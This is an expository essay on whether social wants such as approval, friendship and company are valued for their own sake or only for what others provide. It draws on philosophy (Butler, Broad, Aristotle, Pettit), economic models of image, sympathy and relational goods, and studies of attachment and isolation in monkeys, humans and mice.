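Differences in how much people care about approval could support either view. If everyone learned to value approval because it is useful, people in similar circumstances should care about it to a similar degree. An innate drive that varies in strength, as appetite does, would explain why some don't. But people might also learn at different speeds, or have had parents who gave approval and treats in different proportions. To separate these explanations, we would need to know whether the people who care least about approval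 have gained least from it.

The learning theorist has more trouble explaining why people still want approval when it has no consequences for them. Suppose Ana is on holiday and notices that a waiter dislikes her. She will never see him again, but it bothers her all evening. A single evening proves little, since a learned reward does not lose its value at once. However, Ana has met thousands of strangers whose opinions made no difference to her life, and she should have learned to tell them apart from her neighbours, just as people easily learn which coins a machine will take. The learning theorist can reply that strangers' opinions often do matter a little, since a waiter who dislikes Ana may be slow with her dinner. Experiments on isolation avoid some of this ambiguity because they remove company altogether.

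Byrnes also appeals to his impression of high-functioning sociopaths, who he thinks rely more on learned social strategies than on innate social drives. They are known for getting others to pity them, which is a good way to obtain favours but a poor way to win admiration. If ordinary people wanted admiration only for the favours it brings, we would expect more of them to seek pity instead. But someone everyone pities may later lose jobs and friends, so a person with no innate drive might also avoid seeking pity.

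In May 2025 Byrnes added an argument about timing. He thinks that when people want something, either an innate reward regularly follows it within a second or so, or they are consciously pursuing a further goal. People who enjoy praise are not usually thinking about what it will get them in ten years, so he concludes that praise must trigger an innate reward straight away. A learning theorist would deny that these are the only possibilities. The rats that kept pressing a lever for a cue after the sugar it signalled had become repulsive to them were working for a learned reward, with no innate reward following it. Byrnes's rule implies that such behaviour cannot last, because it requires the innate reward to keep coming, so the disagreement is about how long a learned reward can last without an innate one.

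Byrnes's argument does weaken Skinner's objection that approval varies too much between societies for people to have an innate taste for it. He allows that an innate reward can depend on what a person has learned to recognise. A child has to learn that a medal is a sign of admiration, but might not have to learn to enjoy being admired.

Byrnes wrote in a note added to the post in June 2026 that very little of it still seems worth reading. But in May 2026 he wrote that he was "more confident than ever" about this claim. He now calls the drive Approval Reward, one of four kinds of social reward in his current theory. He thinks it leads people directly to seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms, as well as to want to be liked.

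### Regard and image in economics

Economists can include a want for approval in a model without deciding where it came from. In *Between the gift and the market*, the economic historian Avner Offer (1997) asked why people still exchange so many gifts and favours when they could buy and sell instead. He answered that they also get what he called regard, an attitude of approval that ranges from simple acknowledgement to love.

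Regard is an unusual good. Offer calls each person "a monopolist of his own regard" because nobody else can supply it. The recipient cannot resell it, so Ana can't pass Ben's fondness on to her sister. It also has value only if Ben gives it freely. Offer uses this to explain why people wrap money elaborately or give book tokens instead of cash. A banknote could have come from anyone, but a well-chosen present shows that the giver was thinking about the recipient. Customers similarly doubt a salesman's friendliness because he would be just as friendly to the next person.

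Offer compares the exchange of gifts to a monopoly in which the seller charges each customer the most that customer would pay. The seller must know how much each customer would pay, and the customers must be unable to trade among themselves. These conditions are rare in shops but common among friends, who know each other's tastes and cannot trade each other's affection. A monopolist would keep all the gains, but friends take turns gaining. Ben benefits from the soup one month and Ana from his help with her shelves the next. Offer argues that over the years what they exchange comes out close to its market value, and that they have each other's regard as well.

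As evidence that regard matters, Offer cites the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players tend to reject shares below about 20%, giving up money rather than accepting an insult. They may also want to punish unfairness. Offer considers it reasonable to assume that the capacity for regard is innate, like the capacity for language, because it would have helped our ancestors cooperate.

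Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gave the want for a good image a formula in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). In slightly altered notation, a person chooses how much good to do, a, so as to maximise

(k + m·y)·a − C(a) + x·[γ·E(k | a, y) − δ·E(m | a, y)].

The terms before the square bracket would matter to the person even if nobody were watching. k is how much she cares about doing this kind of good, m is how much she cares about money, y is the pay for each unit of good, and C(a) is the time and trouble it takes. The terms inside the bracket represent her image. E(k | a, y) is how caring an observer would guess she is, given what she did and what it paid, and E(m | a, y) is how greedy. The weights γ and δ measure how much these two opinions matter to her, and x measures how visible her action is.

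Suppose that nobody pays for soup and that everyone cares equally about money, so we can ignore greed. Half the people on Ana's street care about sick neighbours (k = 4) and half do not (k = 0). Making and bringing a pot of soup takes 5 units of effort, γ is 0.5, and everyone on the street can see who carries one (x = 1). If only caring people bring soup, carrying a pot raises the neighbours' guess of a person's k from 0 to 4, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to that person. A caring neighbour then gets 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 and makes the soup. An uncaring one would get 0 − 5 + 2 = −3 and stays at home, so the neighbours' guess is right. If it were dark and nobody could see who brought soup (x = 0), the caring neighbour would get 4 − 5 = −1 and stay at home too.

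If the council began paying people to take soup to the sick, some would do it for the money. Taking soup would then be weaker evidence of kindness and might suggest greed, so it would do less for a person's image. Bénabou and Tirole showed that, for this reason, payment can reduce the total amount of good that people do.

In the formula, Ana cares about the observer's guess, so approval is something in another person's mind. But γ could be large because she enjoys others' good opinion or because a good reputation brings her jobs and favours. Bénabou and Tirole allow for both. An experiment in which people give more when others are watching therefore shows that image matters to them, but not that it is a basic reward.

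### Attitudes need someone to hold them

A defender of the provision view might accept that approval is a basic reward but think this changes nothing important. Approval would be one more thing Ben provides, along with help and conversation, and Ana would still like him for what he provides.

The reply is that approval differs from other things people provide. Ana could get soup from a shop and warmth from a blanket, but Ben's fondness for her is an attitude, which cannot exist unless somebody holds it. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith and Loveliness*, a short commentary on Smith, makes a similar point when it describes praise and blame as valuable or horrible because they reveal what others think of us. Recorded applause in an empty theatre sounds the same as real applause, but nobody there admires the actor. If Ana wants Ben to be fond of her, Ben is part of what she wants as well as its source.

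The defender could reply that Ana wants only to believe that Ben is fond of her, which she could do even if he weren't. Byrnes's drive does respond to beliefs, including unrealistic ones. He thinks people sometimes make drastic changes to their lives because they feel their idols would be impressed, when the idols would not be. Baumeister and Leary likewise say that a person must believe that others care. But every want affects our feelings through our beliefs. A father who wants his daughter to be safe feels relieved once he believes that she is, and we don't conclude that he wanted the belief.

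The reply shows that Ana needs somebody, but not that it has to be Ben. Baumeister and Leary think the need to belong can in principle be directed at anyone, and in the long run a new spouse should do as well as the old one. On this view, people need others but can to some extent replace any one of them.

It also leaves the want centred on Ana. In Broad's terms, wanting Ben's affection is self-centred, though not self-confined. Suppose another neighbour brings Ben soup before Ana does, and he recovers and becomes devoted to that neighbour instead. Ana has what she wanted if she wanted him to be well, but not if she wanted him to be fond of her. In the second case, she may even wish he had stayed ill a little longer.

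## The view that the other person, or the relationship, is wanted for its own sake

Suppose another neighbour's soup cures Ben, and Ana is as glad as if her own had done it. She must have wanted him to recover, and not only to earn his fondness. The other-regarding view concerns wants like this one, while the relationship view concerns wanting a particular person or a tie with that person. Friends usually have both wants, but different arguments support the two views.

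### Butler's argument, step by step

The best-known argument for other-regarding wants builds on Joseph Butler's point that pleasure in a thing presupposes a desire for it. Applied to Ana, it has four steps:

1. Ana is pleased when Ben recovers.
2. People take pleasure in an event only if they wanted it to happen.
3. So Ana wanted Ben to recover before his recovery gave her any pleasure.
4. So her own pleasure is not the only thing she ultimately wants.

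Joel Feinberg's 1958 essay *Psychological Egoism* applies this reasoning to a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln told a fellow passenger on a coach that people are selfish even when they do good. Soon afterwards they passed piglets drowning in the mud while the sow squealed on the bank. Lincoln stopped the coach, ran back and lifted them out. When the passenger asked how this was selfish, Lincoln said that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had gone on without helping. Feinberg answers that a man who cared nothing for the pigs would have had peace of mind anyway.

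Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson found that the fourth step does not follow from the third. Ana's want could itself have been a means to pleasure, and Lincoln's concern for the pigs could have been a means to peace of mind. May explains that Sober and Wilson also thought the second step too strong, since sugar tastes pleasant whatever a person wanted beforehand.

A defender could repair the argument by changing the second step to the claim that people take pleasure in an event only if they wanted it as an end. The conclusion would then follow, but no egoist would accept the new premise, because it already assumes that egoism is false. May adds that the repaired argument would also imply that people never want their own benefit as an end, which hardly any defender of the other-regarding view believes.

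The egoist has another reply, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002). Perhaps Ana did want something particular as an end, but that end was being the one who helped, because she likes having power over how things turn out. This would explain why she is pleased when her own soup works, but not why she is equally pleased when somebody else's does.

Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, defends Butler differently. He argues that happiness consists at least partly in getting what one wants, so people must want things other than happiness before there is any happiness to pursue. John Rawls made a similar point about a perfect altruist, who can do nothing unless somebody else wants something. If Ana only wants to eat whatever Ben would like, and Ben only wants to eat whatever Ana would like, neither can choose a meal. A perfect egoist,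 who wants only his or her own happiness, has the same problem without anyone else being involved. Feinberg imagines a man called Jones who wants to be happy but has nothing to be happy about, because he finds books, music, sport, politics and the countryside dull.

Moran concludes that egoism is either incoherent or empty. It is incoherent if it means that people aim at their own happiness but at none of the particular things that happiness consists in. It is empty if "happiness" covers whatever people aim at, since Ben's recovery could then be one of those things. The argument works well against an egoist who equates happiness with getting what one wants, but less well against a hedonist, who equates it with pleasant feelings, because Jones could still enjoy sugar. And even if everybody must want some things as ends, these could be music and raw shellfish rather than anyone else's good.

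So Butler's argument shows only that Ana's pleasure doesn't prove she was after pleasure, not that other-regarding wants exist. Moran adds that ruling out another's good as an end would be arbitrary when people pursue so many other things as ends. David Hume noticed that people will knowingly neglect their own ease and safety for revenge. If Ana could want an enemy's ruin as an end, it would be strange if she could not want a neighbour's recovery as one. This only removes a reason to doubt that such wants exist, and doesn't show how common they are.

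Sober and Wilson believed that people do have other-regarding wants, and looked to evolution for a better argument. Natural selection has made parents care for their children. For a hedonistic parent to do this, the belief that the child is in trouble would have to cause the parent enough pain, and the parent would have to believe that helping was the best way to end it. A parent who wants the child to do well for the child's own sake needs neither link. If each link worked 95% of the time, the hedonistic parent would fail to help about one time in ten for reasons that would not affect the other parent. Sober and Wilson concluded that selection probably did not leave us with purely egoistic motives.

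The argument depends on how strong the direct desire is. A parent might want the child to do well but want sleep more. If the direct desire outweighed competing desires only 80% of the time, the roundabout mechanism would be more reliable despite its extra links. According to the encyclopedia entry, evolution also often works through feelings in this way, since people run from danger because they are afraid and not merely because they believe it is there. So evolution gives some reason to expect other-regarding wants towards one's children, but little reason to expect them towards a neighbour with flu.

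### Broad's will, donation and leper colony

C. D. Broad tested egoism against particular cases. In one, a man who does not believe in an afterlife makes a will and tells nobody what is in it. He cannot expect to experience anything when his heirs receive their money. He might enjoy imagining their gratitude now, but Broad thought he would enjoy this only if he already cared what they would think of him. He may also like the power of deciding who gets what. But people who make wills commonly consider which relative is poorest, or who would look after a picture, and Broad counted these considerations as other-regarding.

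Broad next considered a man who gives to a charity anonymously and so cannot be showing off. The man may enjoy approving of himself, but Broad argued that he would not approve of himself unless he had given for some other reason.

In both cases, though, the concern may depend on a personal tie. The heirs are the man's relatives and friends, and the charity may be his old college. Broad called a desire for the good of others self-referential if the person would not have it without some connection to them. His example of someone who acts without such a connection is a young priest in Europe who goes to work among lepers in Asia, expecting to catch the disease and die of it. The lepers are not his relatives, friends or benefactors. Broad had no doubt that the priest wants to relieve their suffering. But he accepted that the priest might also hope for heaven and a reputation for holiness, and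 that nobody can prove he would have gone without those hopes.

An egoist might suggest that the priest cannot bear to think about the lepers and goes in order to stop the unpleasant thoughts. Broad first answered that the thoughts would not be unpleasant unless the priest already wanted the lepers to suffer less. This is Butler's argument again, and it has the same weakness, because a person could find the idea of a wound unpleasant much as he does a bad smell. Broad's second answer is better. If the priest wanted to stop thinking about lepers, going to live among them would be a very poor way to do it, and he would do better to stay at home and keep busy. The same answer applies to Lincoln, who might soon have forgotten the pigs. Psychologists later used this idea in experiments on helping, by giving people an easier way to escape their distress.

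Broad thought that people plainly have other-regarding desires, but that most of these depend on some tie to oneself. Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism", which the encyclopedia entry describes, is similar. Kavka held that people rarely act unselfishly, and that when they do, they usually either sacrifice little for a large gain to others or help friends, family or favourite causes.

A tie of this kind does not make a desire selfish. Ana may care about Ben's flu, and not about the flu of a man across town, because Ben is her neighbour. It does not follow that she wants Ben to recover as a means to having a healthy neighbour.

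### A weight on somebody else's payoff

Economists have a simple way to write down a concern like Ana's. Let x_A be what Ana gets and x_B what Ben gets. She then chooses whatever gives the largest value of

U_A = x_A + w·x_B,

where w is the weight she puts on Ben's payoff. If w is zero, she considers only herself. If it is negative, she will pay to harm him. Suppose w is 0.4 and the soup costs her 5 units of effort. If it is worth 10 to Ben, the change in U_A is −5 + 0.4 × 10 = −1, and she stays at home. If he is sicker and it is worth 15, the change is −5 + 0.4 × 15 = 1, and she makes it. In general she helps when Ben's gain is more than 1/w times her cost. Both Broad and Kavka would expect w to be larger for a neighbour than for a stranger, and a small w fits Kavka's idea that most sacrifices are small compared with what others gain.

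The equation can predict what Ana will do without showing why she does it. It may be that w is 0.4 because she wants Ben to be well, or because each unit of good that comes to Ben gives her 0.4 units of pleasure, and she wants the pleasure. Many economists have discussed this using a distinction from Sen's (1977) *Rational Fools*. A person acts from sympathy when her own welfare depends on how others are doing. She acts from commitment when she would be no worse off for doing nothing, but thinks she ought to act. If knowing that strangers are being tortured makes you feel sick, you have sympathy with them. If knowing this doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment.

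Sen called behaviour based on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic", because a sympathetic person is pleased by others' pleasure and may therefore help herself by helping them. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that this need not be the mistake that Butler's defenders warn against, although it sounds like it. For Peacock, Sen's sympathy is primarily a feeling, not a motive. If Ana feels happier on hearing that Ben is better, she is sympathetic in Sen's sense even though she has not acted and so had no motive for acting. When she does act, she may expect to feel better without making this her goal. Peacock therefore denies that sympathetic people, as Sen describes them, must be trying to maximise their own welfare.

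He also notes that Sen defined sympathy as a relation between two people's welfare. If Ana is happy because she wrongly believes that Ben has recovered, she feels the same as if he had, but strictly this is not sympathy, because Ben's welfare has not changed. This suggests a test of what a sympathetic person wants. Suppose Ana can give Ben soup that may cure him, but she leaves the country the next day. If she wanted only the feeling, she would gain nothing from curing him unless she later heard that he had recovered. If she wanted him to be well, she would care only whether the soup was likely to work.

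Sen illustrated commitment with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is indignant. When the second asks which apple he would have taken, he says the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he has the apple he would have chosen.

Suppose the large apple is worth 10 to either boy and the small one 6. By the equation, the first boy would choose the small apple only if 6 + 10w is more than 10 + 6w, so w must be more than 1. But a boy who cared more about his friend's apple than his own should be delighted that his friend took the large one. His indignation suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of good manners, and expected good manners in return. A single weight on the other's payoff cannot explain both his choice and his anger.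 Commitment is therefore a better candidate than sympathy for a motive unrelated to one's own welfare, though a worse one for fondness, since the boy doesn't seem to have wished his friend any particular good.

### Is acting on one's own desire already egoism?

Some people think that even the leper priest is an egoist, because he does what he wants to do. Feinberg replies that this makes egoism true by definition, since an unselfish action would have to be one the agent had no motive to perform. Moran distinguishes the subject of a desire, the person who has it, from its object, which is what that person wants. When Ana wants Ben to recover, she is the subject of the desire, but its object is Ben's recovery.

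Feinberg's reply leaves one claim unrefuted, which is that people act only on their own desires, whatever those desires are for. The philosopher Martin Hollis called this philosophical egoism. Most philosophers think it is true and harmless. Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, accepts Feinberg's argument but thinks this claim is false.

His main example comes from the economist Herbert Gintis, who was standing with his suitcases outside a conference building and could not find the button that opened the door. A passer-by pressed it for him and left without waiting for thanks. Schmid suggests that if someone asked her why she did it, she would naturally answer "because he couldn't find it", not "because I wanted to be helpful". She would be explaining her action by what Gintis was trying to do, without mentioning any desire of her own.

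One could object that the passer-by is giving the reason that justified her action and taking her own desire for granted. Schmid therefore adds a colleague of hers who is standing nearer to the button, knows how it works and sees Gintis struggling, but does nothing. Both had the same justification for helping, so the question of why she pressed it and he didn't is about her motive. Schmid thinks she could still answer that Gintis wanted to get in and her colleague didn't bother to help.

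The standard theory of action, which owes much to Donald Davidson, seems to rule this out. On that theory, a movement is a person's action because some wish or other favourable attitude of that person explains it. If Gintis's desire explained the pressing of the button, the action would have been his and not hers. Schmid answers that she must herself intend to press the button, but that the desire behind her intention can be Gintis's. Through empathy she is aware of his desire and can act on it as directly as people usually act on their own.

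People's explanations of their own actions are weak support for this. Someone who puts up an umbrella will say "because it's raining", without mentioning any wish to stay dry, but she surely has one. The colleague is also a problem for Schmid's view, since he was just as aware of what Gintis wanted. The passer-by must have differed from him in some way, and it is natural to say that she wanted to help and he didn't. Schmid could say instead that she had more empathy, but whether to call her readiness to act on other people's wishes a desire would then be partly a matter of terminology.

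This dispute matters little to the other-regarding view. Feinberg would say that the helper acted on her own desire that Gintis get in, and Schmid that she acted on Gintis's, but neither thinks she was after a benefit for herself. The helper in Schmid's example also gives up almost nothing, and he admits that such help tends to disappear when the helper might miss her train. If he is right, willingness to help strangers is both more common and weaker than we would expect from heroic examples like the leper priest.

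### Aristotle's three friendships

The passer-by wished Gintis well, but she didn't want to know him. Wanting friendship is different. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains why nobody calls a wine lover a friend of wine. Wine cannot return the affection, and wishing it well would be ridiculous. At most, the wine lover hopes it will keep so that he can drink it. Friends wish each other well, and each knows that the other does.

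Aristotle distinguished three kinds of friendship by what the friends love in each other. In friendships of utility, they love the benefits, as business partners do. In friendships of pleasure, they love the enjoyment, as when someone spends time with a friend because he is witty. Both kinds end easily, because people stop being useful or amusing. In friendships of character, two good people love each other for what they are, and each wants good things for the other, for that person's own sake. Aristotle thought these friendships were rare and slow to form, but lasted as long as the friends remained good.

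On the provision view, all friendship is close to the first two kinds. If Ana likes Ben because he puts up her shelves, she should lose interest in him when the shelves are up. But Aristotle held that friends of character are useful and pleasant to each other too. So we cannot conclude that Ana has a friendship of utility just because she benefits from knowing Ben, or even because she would miss the benefits. We would have to know what would be left of the friendship if the benefits stopped.

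Scholars disagree about how selfish the two lesser kinds of friendship are. Aristotle says in some passages that such friends love each other only for what they get, but his general account of friendship requires goodwill. John Cooper argued that even friends of utility come to like each other because they have done each other good, and so wish each other well, within limits, for the other's own sake. His view is more plausible than a sharp division between selfish and unselfish friendships. Two shopkeepers who have traded with each other for thirty years may have become friends through business, but each would probably still visit the other in hospital after both had retired.

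Aristotle's highest kind of friendship, in which people love each other for their good character, also has a problem. If Ana loves Ben for his good character, it is not obvious why she should prefer him to somebody else whose character is just as good. Ben seems to be different because he and Ana already have a history. Aristotle comes closer to this when he says that friends want to spend their days together doing whatever they most value, such as drinking, playing dice, hunting or philosophy. A man who plays dice with his friend wants to spend time with him, in addition to any interest in the winnings or in his friend's good luck.

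### Goods that exist only when people share them

Economists call what the dice players get from playing together a relational good. The political scientist Carole Uhlaner used the idea in 1989 to explain why people go to political meetings when one more person there will hardly affect the outcome. She described relational goods as goods that people can have only jointly, after acting together, and only if they agree that they have them. It also matters who the others are, so somebody who goes to a rally to be among comrades would not get the same good from an equally large crowd at a railway station.

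Benedetto Gui looked for relational goods in ordinary business. In his account, two people dealing face to face can produce something between them besides what they came for. A barber and his customer produce a haircut, and sometimes a conversation that both enjoy. The haircut lasts after the customer leaves, but the conversation exists only while they are having it, and neither could have produced it alone.

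Suppose Ana and Ben could go for a walk. Being good company takes effort, which lowers a person's payoff by 2. If both make the effort, the walk is worth 5 to each, so each gains 3. If only Ana does, while Ben looks at his phone, there is no real conversation, so she loses 2 and he gains nothing. Ana will therefore make the effort only if she expects Ben to. Caring about him does not change this, because with her weight of 0.4 on his payoff, making the effort alone gives her −2 + 0.4 × 0 = −2. Ana can do Ben good by herself when she brings him soup, because he benefits even if he is too ill to thank her, but a friendship needs effort from both of them.

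Robert Sugden drew on Adam Smith's idea of fellow-feeling to explain what people enjoy in sharing things. Smith observed that a man who has read a book so often that it bores him can still take pleasure in reading it to a friend, because he enjoys the friend's surprise and the fact that they feel it together. Hume objected that if all sympathy were pleasant, a hospital would be more entertaining than a ball. Smith replied that a person who shares someone's grief does feel grief, but that it is pleasant in itself for both to notice that their feelings agree.

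This differs from the sympathy that Sen described. If Ana's welfare simply rises and falls with Ben's, his sadness can only make her sadder. On Smith's account, two people at a funeral can each be less unhappy because they are there together, even though each also bears the other's grief. Sugden thought this correspondence of feelings was an important source of the value people find in relational goods. In the shared moment on the doorstep, for example, Ana enjoys seeing that she and Ben are pleased about the same thing, so she would not get that enjoyment if he were smiling at something on his phone.

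On the provision view, people could in principle get relational goods without one another, but a conversation requires another person. This objection holds even if, as a defender of the view might say, Ben helps to supply a good that Ana enjoys. Relational goods do not, however, establish that Ana needs Ben in particular. A tennis player needs an opponent to have a match, but may be happy with anyone of the right standard. Relational goods are therefore better evidence that people want shared activities as ends than that they want particular partners. Uhlaner's comrades are in between, since not just anyone will do, but any of several hundred people might.

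### Love as a readiness to care

Philip Pettit's account of love explains better why a particular person matters. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that someone who loves you cares for you now and is also ready to care for you if circumstances change. His example is Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, in which Gwendolen is devoted to Jack because she believes his name is Ernest. Jack has all the affection he could want, but he would lose it if she found out that he was called Jack, so he does not really have her love.

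Suppose two friends each visited Ana ten times last year when she was ill. One would have come even if it had meant a long drive. The other came because he worked across the road, and would have stopped if he had changed jobs. He did not change jobs, so Ana received the same care from both. On Pettit's account, she still had something from the first friend that she did not have from the second, because the first was ready to keep visiting if circumstances changed. That readiness need not cover every change, and a friend who stopped visiting because Ana had robbed him might still have loved her.

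Exchange theorists would agree that the friend who would have driven is worth more, since Ana may need help again. If that were the only reason, Ana would value her friend's readiness to help only for the care it might lead to. She should then stop valuing it once she had no chance of needing care again.

Suppose an old woman finds her late husband's diary and reads that he had always planned to leave her if she lost her money. She never lost it, and he was kind to her for forty years. The discovery does not reduce the care she received, and he can give her no more. Most people would still expect it to hurt her very much. An exchange theorist could say that she has merely learned to value loyalty because it is usually useful, and that she still values it now that it no longer is. That may be right, but she would still want to have been loved, and not only to have been looked after.

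The example is only a thought experiment, and Pettit's claim is about what love is, not what everybody wants. The widow's want is also still centred on herself, since she wants his love for her. But the example does identify what she wanted, which was for this man to have been ready to care for her. She could not have got that from a nurse who gave the same care, or even from another man who really was ready.

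### Where the two views part

Aristotle noticed that people can wish someone well without wanting a relationship with them. Spectators at a contest may take a liking to a competitor they have never met and hope that he wins, but they would not go to any trouble for him. Aristotle called this goodwill, and thought it was the beginning of friendship but not yet friendship. Broad's anonymous donor does go to trouble for the people he helps, but he can get everything he wants without meeting them, and he makes sure that they cannot thank him.

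People can also want a relationship with someone without putting that person's good first. A father may want his grown-up son to live nearby so much that he discourages him from taking a better job abroad. He may want his son in particular, rather than money or help with the garden, and no other young man could take his son's place. Aristotle doubted whether even good friends wish each other the greatest goods, such as becoming gods, since a god would be too far above them to remain their friend.

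A conflict between the two wants can show which is stronger. Suppose Ben is offered a job in Lisbon that would suit him perfectly. If Ana wants only his good, she will be glad and help him pack, but if she wants only his company, she will be sorry and may bring up the high rents to discourage him. A real friend would probably be both glad and sorry, and help him pack anyway. Aristotle gives the example of mothers who let others bring up their children. These mothers still love their children and, if they cannot also be loved in return, seem content to see them do well.

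## Are social wants learned from other rewards?

Ana may now want Ben's company for its own sake, even if she learned to want it because company used to bring her food, warmth and help. Claims about where a want came from are easier to test than claims about what she wants now, at least in animals. An experimenter can give an infant animal milk from one source and comfort from another, or give an adult everything it needs except company, and then watch what it looks for.

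Researchers disagree about which social rewards are innate, according to *Defining Social Reward*, a review by Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues of 384 experimental studies of humans and other animals. Some think infants learn to value social rewards early in life because they serve needs such as food and shelter. Others think infants are born preferring happy faces and touch.

### Harlow's cloth and wire mothers

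Most psychologists of the 1950s shared Dollard and Miller's view that infants learn to love their mothers through feeding. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes an experiment that separated milk from a mother's other features. Eight newborn macaque monkeys each lived with two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was a frame of bare wire mesh. Both gave off heat. Four infants got milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire mother, and a recorder measured how long each infant spent on each mother.

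Both groups strongly preferred the cloth mother, and the preference lasted through 165 days of testing. In a film of the experiment provided by the publisher Macmillan, an infant that depends on the wire mother for milk feeds from her and then returns to the cloth mother. The infant spent 17 to 18 hours a day with the cloth mother.

The four infants fed by the wire mother responded to her less as they grew older, and to the cloth mother more. If infants learned to love whatever fed them, each feed should have made the wire mother more attractive to these four. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) also describes frightening the infants with a mechanical teddy bear that beat a drum. They overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them.

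Four other infants had grown up without any artificial mother. When they were 250 days old and eating solid food, Harlow attached a cloth mother and a wire mother to each of their cages. Neither gave milk. The infants screamed and kept as far away as they could for the first day or two, then began to climb on the figures. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. Infants raised with cloth mothers had spent about twice as long on them. This may mean that early experience strengthens the attachment, but these four were also older when Harlow measured them.

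Harlow thought that lasting affection was further evidence that infants don't learn affection from food, since wants that animals learn from food fade quickly once the food stops. He took the cloth mothers away from the first four infants after about 165 days and tested the infants for six months, during which their attachment hardly weakened. However, in some of these tests the infants could climb on the cloth mother again, so they still got comfort from her, though rarely.

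These results refute the theory that infants become attached to their mothers only because of milk, but they do not show that an infant monkey wants another monkey. The cloth mother was an inanimate object, and the "contact comfort" Harlow said it provided may itself be a non-social reward. If so, a learning theorist can add contact comfort to milk as a reward that explains attachment.

Two of Harlow's observations suggest that the infants wanted more than softness. When he put them in a strange room without the cloth mother, they often clutched a cloth nappy, but it never calmed them. When he put the cloth mother in the room under a clear plastic box, they were much less upset than when she was absent, even though they couldn't touch her. Neither observation is decisive, because a nappy is a poor thing to cling to and the sight of the mother could have become a learned signal of comfort.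 But both fit the idea that the infants had become attached to a particular object, which they had first approached because it was soft.

Harlow's first infant supports this idea too. It was born a month early, before he had designed a face, so its cloth mother had a plain wooden ball for a head. After 180 days, Harlow gave it two cloth mothers with painted faces. The infant turned each head around to show only the blank back, and did so again whenever he turned the face forward. Later it pulled the heads off. This was only one monkey, but it is hard to think of a benefit that a blank head provides and a painted one does not.

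### Goslings and imprinting

The psychiatrist John Bowlby also doubted that infants love their mothers because of milk. As Harlow reports, Bowlby proposed that infants have separate needs for food, for clinging, and for seeking out the mother's face. Bowlby drew on research into imprinting, the process by which a young bird becomes attached to a parent. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees. This is normally its mother, but the zoologist Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him instead. Goslings find their own food, so being fed does not explain why they follow their mother.

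Imprinting shows that a want can be learned without being learned from other rewards. A gosling is born with a tendency to follow large moving things, and experience determines which one it follows. The goslings that followed Lorenz learned to follow him, but not by finding that he led them to grass. Ana could likewise have been born ready to become attached to whoever was around, and then learned to be attached to the particular people she grew up with.

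Geese are poor evidence about people, however. Human babies take months to become attached to a particular person, and by then that person has usually fed, warmed, held and talked to them thousands of times. Harlow chose monkeys partly because a newborn monkey can already move well enough for an experimenter to measure what it seeks. By the time a human baby can move that well, nobody can separate the causes of its attachment.

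### Ten hours alone

In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) had forty healthy adults spend from nine in the morning to seven in the evening alone in a room. The volunteers had food, puzzles and nonfiction to read, but no phone or email. On another day they went ten hours without food, and on a third they lived as usual. At the end of each day they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities, and flowers.

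After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than when it began. Their craving for company averaged 66 on a scale from 0 to 100, while their craving for food after fasting averaged 80. The researchers focused on a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine cells. In the spots that responded most to reward and novelty in each person, pictures of food produced more activity after fasting than after isolation, and pictures of company produced more after isolation than after fasting. Across the whole anatomically defined region, the researchers found this difference for food but not for company.

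Surprisingly, neither fasting nor isolation significantly increased the midbrain's response to what people had gone without, compared with an ordinary day. The clearest change was that the midbrain responded less to food after isolation. Tomova and colleagues suggest that going without something narrows people's interest to that thing, rather than simply making them want it more.

They also trained a computer program to distinguish, from hungry people's midbrain activity, whether they were looking at food or flowers. When the program was used to distinguish whether isolated people were looking at company or flowers, it was right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But it was also right 53% of the time for people who had not been isolated. A more direct comparison found that the response to company after isolation was more like hungry people's response to food than the response to food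 on the ordinary day. Together, these results show a modest likeness between loneliness and hunger.

A later study, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, also found that going without food increased hunger almost twice as much as isolation increased loneliness. Isolated participants were no hungrier than usual, and those who went without food were no lonelier. This counts against the crude theory that adults who miss company are really missing food.

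Neither study shows that the want for company is innate. Smokers learn to want cigarettes, yet a heavy smoker craves one after ten hours without smoking, and Tomova and colleagues note that craving for drugs activates the same part of the midbrain. People could also have learned to want company in childhood and still miss it keenly as adults. The researchers excluded people who lived alone or felt lonely, so their participants had had plenty of opportunity to get used to company.

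### Brain cells that respond to company

Researchers can go further in mice by switching particular brain cells on and off. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and measured how much time they spent together once reunited. The longer the separation, the more contact the mice sought, up to a limit at about five days. An hour together was then enough to satisfy them.

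The researchers looked for the cause in the hypothalamus, which also regulates hunger, thirst and sleep. They found one group of cells that was active while a mouse was alone, stopped when another mouse joined it, and started again when that mouse left. A different group was active during reunions. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation cells, mice that already had company sought more contact. These mice also avoided the place where this happened, which suggests that it felt unpleasant. Lonely mice became less interested in company when the researchers either switched off the isolation cells or switched on the reunion cells. Mice also preferred the place where the researchers switched on their reunion cells.

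This is better evidence for an innate need than craving in human adults is. The isolation and reunion cells belong to distinct genetic types, and they oppose each other much as the cells for hunger and fullness do. Food deprivation did not activate them. Money is a powerful learned reward, but nobody has found cells that track how long someone has gone without being paid. The mice also wanted company more with each day alone, even though they had unlimited food and water. Under the simple learning rule, the value of company would not change while a mouse was alone.

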